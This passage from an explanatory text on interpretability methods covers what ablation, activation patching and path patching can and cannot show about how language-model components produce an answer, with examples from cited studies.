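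| The effect recurs with zeros, means and resampled values | The effect doesn't come from one choice of replacement | How the members work together |
| A kept set reproduces the answer | The set is sufficient under the conditions of the test | Whether the intact model relies on it, and how many other sets would work |
| Removals and restorations fit an AND, OR or ADDER pattern | The components behave this way for this pair of prompts | Whether the pattern is a mixture |

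Even a claim about one task depends on which altered prompts the experimenter uses. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that identify the person, but not those that make the model answer with a country.

The replacement value can affect one part of a result and leave another unchanged. Hochman and colleagues repeated their search, giving each skipped layer a copy of the latest representation on the path instead of the Bill Gates values. The alternative paths stayed about the same length but ended three to four layers later on average. The number of layers a fact needs is therefore better supported than the layer where the alternative path ends.

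A claim about the mechanism needs evidence about what passes between components. Suppose removing A lowers the margin, and B runs after A. A may affect the answer only through B, or it may affect the answer directly while B uses A's output to strengthen or weaken the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components can't distinguish these arrangements. Path patching can distinguish them because it changes only what A sends to one chosen destination. If changing only A's direct path to the output moves the margin, at least part of A's influence doesn't pass through B.
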